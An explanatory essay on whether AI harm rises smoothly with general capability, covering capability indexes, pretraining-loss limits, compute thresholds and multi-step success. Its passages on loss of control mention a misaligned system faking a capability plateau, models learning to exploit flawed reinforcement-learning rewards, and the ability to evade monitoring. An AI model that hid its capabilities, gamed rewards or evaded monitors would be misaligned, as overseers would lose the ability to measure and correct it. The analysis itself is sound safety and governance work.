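# Does potential harm from AI scale smoothly with general capability?

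## What it means for harm to scale with capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have improved at many kinds of work, from writing software to answering biology questions. Researchers use the term *general capability* for what a model's scores on many tests have in common, and they usually summarise it as one number. The same improvement could help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and it could make AI systems harder to control. AI safety researchers have not settled whether the potential for harm rises in step with general capability or appears at particular points that differ by type of harm.

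The answer matters for deciding which threat to prepare for first. If every harm grows steadily with general capability, a government can track that capability and expect small incidents before large ones. If each harm begins at a different level of capability, the government has to track each one separately, because several years without a biological incident would be no guide to the risk from hacking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work and acting late can leave society vulnerable. Waiting for more evidence adds little risk where harm builds up gradually, but it may add a great deal where the evidence and the damage arrive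 together.

### Monotonic, smooth and common

People who say that harm scales with capability may mean any of three things. Harm is *monotonic* if it never falls as capability rises, whether it increases steadily or suddenly. It is *smooth* if small gains in capability bring only small increases in harm. It is *common* if every kind of harm follows the same curve, so that knowing a model's general capability is enough to know the level of each harm.

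The table gives made-up amounts of three harms, in arbitrary units, at five levels of general capability.

| Harm | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Monotonic? | Smooth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | Yes | No |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | No | Yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 2 | No | No |

Harm A never falls, but it jumps between levels 3 and 4, and an analyst who measured it only up to level 3 would see a flat line. Harm B changes by one unit at a time and eventually declines, as fraud might if banks adopted the models that fraudsters already had. Harm C jumps and then falls sharply, which could happen if attackers got a new tool one generation before defenders did. No single curve fits all three, so the common claim fails here even though A is monotonic and B is smooth. If A and B instead had the same values as C, only the common claim would hold,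 because one curve would fit every harm but would both jump and fall.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore weak evidence for the others. Which threat comes first depends mostly on whether and how the common claim fails. How much warning people get depends on how smoothly harm scales with capability.

### From a model's skill to expected harm

*Misuse* is when people use an AI system to do harm, while *loss of control* is when the system itself does harm by acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a demanding definition of loss of control from Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The two categories can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes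 that people could also deliberately cause loss of control by releasing systems built to act with great independence.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that would help cause severe harm in one domain, such as biology or hacking. A model can have such an ability but rarely or never use it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other institutions, therefore separated tests of what a model can do from tests of its *propensity*, or how often it behaves in a given way.

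*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. Its size depends on the comparison, which varies among the company policies collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 compares a model's help with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's biology threshold of April 2025 compares it with the tools available in 2021.

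To turn skill into harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply three factors for each route by which misuse could occur:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Expected harm per year is $E[H] = N \times P \times h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts per year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm each success causes. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, one in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. Expected harm is then $2 million a year. If a new model raises each factor by 50%, expected harm more than triples to $6.75 million, because the three increases multiply.

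A model's skill most directly affects $P$. It can also raise $N$, by reducing the resources each attempt takes or by letting less skilled people make attempts, and it can raise $h$ if it opens up larger targets. It does not by itself change how many people want to do harm or how easily they can get physical materials. In their calculation for cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues allow AI to increase the number of attempts and, on some routes, the chance of success, but they hold the harm per success fixed. They warn that this may underestimate $N$, because once systems can run attacks on their own at machine speed, the volume of attacks may depend on AI's capabilities rather than on the number of attackers.

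Their calculation also counts no benefit to defenders, so it assumes that a more capable model can only add harm. Their illustrative total for additional cyber harm is about $67.9 billion a year, of which some 73 per cent comes from high-volume, low-skill crime such as phishing. If defensive AI offset three quarters of that portion, the total would drop to about $30.7 billion. The inputs are the researchers' own rough estimates, so the size of the change matters more than either figure.

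*Exposure* is how easily people who would misuse a model can reach its capability, given how its developer releases and guards it. Anterola and colleagues represent it as a multiplier on AI-enabled harm. Public access through a company's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less than 1, and open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, can count as more than 1. The same model can therefore have different levels of potential harm, so a curve of harm against capability has a definite shape only if exposure is held constant.

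The formula can also cover loss of control if $N$ counts the times a system acts against its operators. $N$ is then the number of opportunities the system has multiplied by its propensity to take them. That propensity depends on how developers train the system and need not rise or fall with capability, so a forecast based on capability alone leaves out one of the terms.

### True jumps and steep stretches

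A rise in harm can be sudden in two different senses. Jan Kulveit, in the essay *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), traces many disagreements about AI safety to whether people expect "true discontinuities" or just "steep bits". His example of a true discontinuity is the Heaviside step function, which equals 0 below some point and 1 above it. However small a step one takes across that point, the whole change happens at once. A steep continuous curve can look the same from a distance. Take

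$$H(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10c}}$$

where $c$ is capability measured from the middle of the rise. Harm climbs from 1 per cent of its maximum to 99 per cent as $c$ goes from about −0.46 to 0.46. Most people would call that a cliff, but it has a halfway point, and a developer who moves in small enough steps can stop there. Smoothness is the stricter condition, since a curve can be continuous everywhere and still far too steep to count as smooth.

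Kulveit values continuity because it produces intermediate systems, such as models that are fairly general but bounded, or that have begun to deceive but do it badly. Suppose a developer repeatedly tests a large model during training on tasks that would reveal deception. If ability grows continuously, the model does not go from hopeless at deception to lethal in one training step. The developer can see the ability rising faster and pause, and researchers get more than one attempt at making such systems safe. They might also use early aligned systems to help align later ones. Kulveit says explicitly that this is not enough for safety, because people could control each individual system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

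Several readers doubted that the distinction matters. One asked what difference continuity would make if a system improved from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours, and added that even two years would probably be wasted, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit answered that a system able to learn so fast would have had impressive predecessors, and that developers control how long training runs, so they could halt it if they monitored it quickly enough. Another reader replied that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at about human level until it was far stronger. A third argued that a steep transition is equivalent to a discontinuous one if it finishes before overseers can notice, decide and act.

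That last formulation seems the most useful, because it compares the length of the steep stretch with the time people need to respond. That time depends on the harm. A software company may be able to repair a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, make and distribute. The same rise in capability over six months could therefore be slow enough for the company to keep up with, but too fast for a vaccine to be ready in time.

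### What runs along the horizontal axis

How steep a curve looks also depends on what is on the horizontal axis. This could be the computing power used in training, the pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training), a capability index that combines many benchmarks, calendar time, or the sequence of released models.

A harm can rise smoothly with capability and still speed up suddenly in calendar time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same unseen data from the company's own code. Log-perplexity, another expression of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If a harm rose in a straight line as loss fell, an increase that took a year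 before February 2026 would take about seven weeks afterwards, even though the relationship between harm and loss had not changed.

Capability can also change while loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that at a fixed perplexity, open-weight reasoning models' scores on one capability index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the open-weight frontier. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. If it does, a danger that rose gradually with the index would rise almost vertically when plotted against loss. Computing power has a similar weakness, and Koessler, Schuett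 and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk". However, developers can measure and forecast it early.

If two measures of capability rank all models in the same order, a harm that is monotonic on one is monotonic on the other, and harms that follow the same curve on one also do so on the other. The steepness of a curve can still differ between the measures, because stretching part of the capability axis flattens the curve above it. In practice, loss, computing power and benchmark scores do not rank models identically, so a harm can even appear to fall with one measure and rise with another.

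Even if harm rises continuously with capability, it can jump between releases. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Continuity assumptions* objected that nobody builds an AI for every point along the curve, and that the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was plainly discrete. On the steep curve above, if one model is released at $c = -0.5$ and the next at $c = 0.5$, harm goes from 0.7 per cent of its maximum to 99.3 per cent, and the public never uses a model in between. The developer might, since intermediate versions exist during training. Whether a continuous rise gives any warning can therefore depend on whether someone tests those versions and tells others what they find.

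### The main positions

Among current work, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) comes closest to the view that one smooth curve governs everything. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Perplexity would then be a natural measure for shared safety standards. But this argument supports using a common scale more than it supports the claim that harm rises smoothly along it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki writes that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression" and expects more of them within a particular range of perplexity, without knowing what they will be. The argument for smoothness comes from a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda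 and Koyejo, summarised in *Why science fiction scenarios of AI's emergent behavior*, which held that a model's rate of small errors declines slowly with scale and that apparent leaps may come from the way researchers score the results.

Others expect a separate threshold in each domain. The forum post *There is no IQ for AI* criticizes arguments about the speed of AI progress for assuming a general "power level" instead of considering distinct capabilities. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe current abilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some hard tasks and failing at simpler ones. Company policies already set separate thresholds for biology and hacking, but companies define them differently. Anterola and colleagues observe that OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected, so the same abilities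 could cross one and not the other. These policy thresholds are decisions about when to act, and harm need not jump when a model crosses one. If different abilities rose closely together, the thresholds for harm in each domain could still be separate, but a single measure of general capability could predict when a model would reach each one.

A third position is that loss of control has a late, sharp threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.99 others on average, the reaction shrinks to almost nothing after a thousand generations, but if each produces 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. The mechanics are the same on both sides of 1, and the outcome after any fixed number of generations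 is a continuous function of the multiplication factor, so this is one of Kulveit's steep stretches. AI systems that build better AI systems could form a similar chain reaction. The page also cites humans, who went to the moon with brains much like those of chimpanzees but three or four times larger. That is a single case, and the page concedes that AI, which had some knowledge of language and science from the start, may not meet the same thresholds.

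Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that AI systems keep improving until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. They treat the possibility of a sharp rise as a reason to act early. A commenter on Kulveit's essay similarly argued that even with slow progress, AI would at some level of capability become able to kill everyone, and at some level people with AI's help would become able to prevent it, so what matters is which level comes first. Kulveit replied that people might steer towards a path on which no single system ever gains that power. The commenter doubted this because defenders have to work within laws and norms and cannot fully trust their own AI, while a system outside human control would face none of those limits.

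## Measuring general capability, and limits tied to a single measure

Anyone who wants to predict harm from general capability needs a measure of that capability. Available measures include indexes built from benchmark scores, the loss a model reaches in pretraining, and the computing power used to train it. Legislators have already written limits on computing power into law, and OpenAI's chief scientist wants AI companies to agree on limits based on loss. Whether such limits would work depends on how closely each measure tracks the abilities that matter for harm.

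### One score from many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models all score close to the maximum and the test no longer shows which is better. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

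The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. It resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has one capability, $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$, for how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

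A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 per cent. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. It has to estimate them all at once, because a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks.

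Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 50 per cent on the hard one. At a capability of 160, the scores should be 95 and 73 per cent. The same improvement adds 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one, so judging by the easy benchmark alone, progress would seem to have nearly stopped. The formula can also be used to calculate a model's capability from its score. A model that took only the easy benchmark and scored 73 per cent has a capability of 140, and one that took only the hard benchmark and scored 50 per cent has a capability of 150. The two can be compared although they took different benchmarks, provided that enough other models took both to establish the difficulties.

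The scale is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. A score of 150 does not mean 15 per cent more capability than a score of 130. Whether two 10-point steps are equal also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so a graph of harm against ECI can show whether harm ever falls as capability increases, but it is weaker evidence about how steeply harm rises.

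Time horizons, which measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, have a similar problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes without an unusual gain in ability.

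The index also depends on which tests go into it. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and adds its own tests and independent leaderboards to the results that developers choose to publish. It warns that developers can still optimise for particular benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models seem to do so more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

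### What the common factor leaves out

Fitting a single capability score to each model does not show that one score is enough. Principal component analysis is a more direct check. It finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied it to publicly available language models' scores on standard benchmarks. The first component explained roughly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together about 97 per cent. The second and third mostly separated models by their skill at reasoning and programming.

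Greg Burnham ran a similar analysis on newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After removing the general component, he found that the main remaining difference separated models that were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. He called this difference "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest examples of the first kind. The difference could matter for harm, because a model that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer can help a hacker in ways that a model with the same overall score but more skill at geometry can't.

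Individual tests can also depart from the general trend for years. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Progress on two other measures in the study also sped up, but results on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 stayed on a single straight line. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such restrictions. If that is right, how fast an ability improves depends partly on what developers train for, and a dangerous ability that nobody trains for might lag behind the index.

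Such departures fit the argument in *There is no IQ for AI* against a general "power level", although models that do well on one test usually do well on others. That correlation has a different basis from the one behind human IQ, which psychologists find among people of the same age who took the same tests. A sample of AI models usually spans several years, during which developers increased computing power, data and training effort together. Almost any two abilities that improved over those years will correlate, even if neither contributes to the other. The common factor among models may therefore reflect how companies have built them so far, and it could weaken if companies began to specialise.

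A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters when monitoring a particular danger. Suppose a hazard test has a correlation of 0.9 with the index across models from several years, whose index scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The index then explains 81 per cent of the variation in the hazard test. Among the leading models of a single year, the standard deviation might be only 3 points. If individual models scatter around the trend as widely as before, the correlation within this group falls to about 0.53 and the index explains only 28 per cent of the variation. An index that tracks the growth of a hazard well over several years would therefore be a poor guide to which of a single year's leading models is the most dangerous.

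The scatter also limits how precisely an index could predict when a model will reach a given level of hazard. In the same example, about one model in six would be far enough above the trend to match a typical model that scores 5 points higher on the index. If the index rises 14 points a year, such a model would reach that level of hazard about four months early. That error is small for a long-range forecast but large for a company deciding whether its next release needs stronger safeguards.

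### Whether hazard tests follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how strongly scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. They measured each model's general capability by its score on the first principal component of many models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks, then calculated how closely the ranking of models by that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. The title refers to the practice they were criticizing, which is presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

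Several tests meant to measure safety mostly measured general capability. They included TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Capability was much more weakly linked to scores for bias, resistance to users trying to get round safeguards, and how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security, more capable models answered more questions correctly and so were rated less safe.

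Dangerous knowledge rose with general knowledge, as one would expect of models trained on the same broad range of text, but a model's behaviour depended more on choices its developer made after pretraining. This is the most useful result for the question of how harm scales, because it supports the common claim that harm rises with general capability in the case of knowledge and counts against it in the case of behaviour. However, the study covered only models from 2024 and earlier, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from completing a project in a laboratory or on a network.

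Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a newer index, the Cyber ECI, that measures cyber capabilities separately from general capability. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on it, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. A separate index can reveal a gap that the general one hides. But having one does not show that such a gap is large, and a model that leads on general capability would normally be expected to do well on both.

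### Abilities that appeared as loss fell

Pretraining loss does not depend on a choice of benchmarks. During pretraining a language model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over a text of $T$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

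Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers calculate the loss on text kept out of training, because a model could do well on its training text by memorising it.

The table below gives the figures supporting Pachocki's case for this measure, as reported by overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and by 杨 in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026). The second column converts each loss into the model's average (geometric mean) probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

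| Loss | Probability of correct token (%) | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above about 45 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47 | Later model | Solving open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51 | Expected | Unknown |

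The changes in loss are small. The average probability of the correct token rose by only about ten percentage points between a chatbot that could hold a conversation and a model that solved open math problems. Pachocki expects more new abilities in the range shown in the last row, and he thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The table is weaker evidence for thresholds than it may seem. Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after the fact, using one company's models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The table also doesn't show what happened between its landmarks. Skill at finding software flaws might have jumped when loss reached 0.80, or it might have grown steadily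 from 0.90 and become useful at 0.80. Researchers would have to run the same hazard test on many versions of a model as its loss fell to tell which happened.

The data also have technical problems. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could shift the figures, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out text. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Critics pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which is also what OpenAI tests them on. This last problem may not matter much, because Ivanov found that loss on code correlated strongly with loss on web pages and other text across 19 open-weight models.

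杨 lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged, including that nobody knows how low loss can go, since some of what people write is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the error that a better model could still eliminate, but only a twentieth if the lowest possible loss is 0.30. Equal steps in loss could therefore bring increasingly large gains in ability as models approach the minimum, and a harm could appear to rise steeply as loss falls for that reason alone.

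### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan replied on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve and a comparison of models on two measures, the second of which was Anthropic's internal capability index. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic builds this index from internal and external benchmarks using Epoch's method. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these values for four OpenAI models, with loss on OpenAI's scale.

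| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points. If a point represents about as much progress on Anthropic's index as on Epoch AI's, that gap equals 13 months of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-highest index score. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch's public index gives o1 and o3 similar scores of about 143 and 147, so the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

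Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to work through problems at length before answering, and it released GPT-4.5 as a conventional model without that training. This is compatible with Pachocki's view if later training draws on abilities that pretraining has already created. Loss would then measure a model's potential, and the index would measure how much of that potential its developer has put to use. These figures cannot rule out that GPT-4.5 is an unfinished model with more potential than o3. But people can only misuse abilities that someone has drawn out of a model. GPT-4 had reached a loss of 0.91 by early 2023, and o1 did not appear until late 2024, so any harm that required o1's reasoning would have come more than a year after a model reached the loss that made it possible.

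The two measures also show different patterns of recent progress. Cotra and Denain showed that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but METR found no matching break in Epoch's index or its own, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that improving this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. They hypothesize that OpenAI may have relied mainly on better use of output until 2025 and mainly on better pretraining in 2026, while overall capability rose at a steady rate. If they are right, a harm that follows overall capability need not have accelerated in 2026, even though one might infer from a graph of loss that it did.

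The two companies' loss figures cannot be compared directly because each company measures loss on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains. The same model would get a lower loss on repetitive code than on varied code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company might correspond to 0.70 or 0.90 at the other. Only the direction and relative speed of change can be compared, and even those with caution. Techkoll reports that METR also saw signs of a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, though the change was less distinct than in OpenAI's.

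### A limit on loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. The companies would then move on to the next limit. 杨 gives a new generation of tools for monitoring models' chains of reasoning as an example of a milestone.

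The proposal has an advantage over tests for particular dangers, such as help with a known kind of attack, because evaluators cannot write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of. Researchers can measure loss for every model, including during training, and Kaplan agrees that they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If unforeseen abilities tend to appear as loss falls, stopping training at a chosen loss gives researchers time to look for them.

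Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily evade a limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. An inspector would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's post discusses independent testers and evaluators working inside the companies.

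The third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. This training rewards a model for its results, and if the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit would then be counterproductive for loss of control in particular, because it would hold back a model's knowledge while encouraging the training most likely to distort its behaviour. The objection depends on how companies would respond, which nobody has observed, and a limit that also covered reinforcement learning would largely avoid it.

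Ivanov's comparison of open-weight models suggests how long a loss limit might delay a harm. Their ECI rose by about 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best of them overall. Suppose some harm becomes possible 14 points above today's best model. Models would reach that level in about a year without a limit and in about two years with loss held fixed, or anywhere from one and a half to three years given the uncertainty in the 6.9-point rate. So the limit would delay the harm without preventing it. Even this delay assumes that closed models behave like open ones and that companies would not put more into reinforcement learning once the limit applied.

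A loss limit requires models above the limit to be generally more dangerous than models below it, for every harm the limit is meant to prevent. The four OpenAI models already break that ordering for general capability. There is little reason to expect it for propensity, because several measures of behaviour followed capability only weakly in the *Safetywashing* study. The limit does not require harm to rise smoothly, and the case for it is stronger if abilities arrive suddenly, because waiting for warning signs is then more dangerous.

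Kaplan would track several measures together: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers than loss is, but most of them can only be measured once a model exists. A company could use loss to decide when to begin careful testing and the other measures to decide whether to continue. That is compatible with Pachocki's wording, which always allowed for measurements besides loss, but it leaves open what a company should do when the measures give conflicting results.

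### Legal thresholds in computing power

Governments chose an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$. Developers of models above these thresholds have additional obligations, on the assumption that the most capable models are the ones that took the most computation to train.

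In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws with thresholds on training computation are largely based on the assumption that more advanced AI will come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer when they answer. A training threshold does not count computation during use. Two users of the same system could therefore get quite different levels of ability from it, depending on how much computation they pay for, and the law would treat both cases alike.

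Anthropic's recent disclosures suggest that the gap is already large. The company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations each, and many used far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Some of these models were among the most capable in the world at release. In an earlier statement, published by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

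Computing power can also overstate a model's capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

Those improvements also change which abilities a fixed threshold covers. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today will take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in a year, and will drop below the European threshold in about 15 months. A law that at first covers the few companies able to afford a dangerous ability will therefore miss the many that can afford it later.

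If a threshold covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing, but if it misses a dangerous one, the law may not require anyone to test that model. This is a reason to set the threshold low and use it only to decide who must run further evaluations, which is roughly the role that Koessler and colleagues recommended for computing power. But legislators would have to divide the threshold by about six every year to keep covering the same abilities, and each cut would bring in more developers whose models are far from the frontier.

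## Why steady gains in skill can produce sudden jumps in success

Even a perfect measure of general capability would not directly show how much harm a model could do. Severe harm often depends on finishing a whole task, and skill at the parts can improve steadily while the chance of finishing stays near zero and then climbs quickly. This can happen because a task has many steps, because one step holds back the others, because many people fall just short of the skill they need, or because a test gives no credit for partial success. The worked examples below use illustrative numbers that keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe any real attack.

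### Chains of steps

If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, the chance of completing the task is $p^n$. The table applies this formula to a hypothetical 32-step task.

| Success per step | Errors per step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 72% |

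Between the first row and the last, overall success rises about 21-fold. Someone who tested only single steps would see a rise from 90 to 99 per cent, which looks like progress slowing down near a ceiling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to give the length of task, $H$, that a model completes with a chosen success rate $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

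With $s$ set at one half, a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right can manage about 7 steps. At 99 per cent it can manage 69, and at 99.9 per cent about 693. Short tests may therefore show diminishing returns while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

Whether the rise looks sudden depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Suppose each equal gain in capability halves the error rate. For the 32-step task, overall success goes from 10 to 90 per cent as errors fall from 6.9 to 0.33 per cent, which takes between four and five halvings. A 320-step task needs almost exactly the same number of halvings to make that rise, but the rise starts about 3.3 halvings later. On this axis, extra steps delay the rise without making it steeper. If errors halved once a year, the two tasks would become feasible about three years apart. Two harms that depend on the same general capability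 could therefore arrive years apart just because one takes more steps.

Some tasks offer alternative routes instead. If either of two routes is enough, and they succeed with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and fail independently, overall success is

$$1 - (1 - p)(1 - q)$$

If an attacker has two independent routes that each work, for example, 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 51 per cent. If the attacker needed both to work, the chance would be 9 per cent. Alternative routes also make the success rate start rising earlier, because the easiest route is enough to start the rise.

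Anterola and colleagues use both formulas to estimate $P$, the chance that an attempt succeeds. They divide each kind of attack into stages, multiply the probabilities of the stages that must all succeed, and apply the second formula to any stage an attacker can pass in more than one way. They then calculate expected harm with and without AI for each kind of attack and add the differences.

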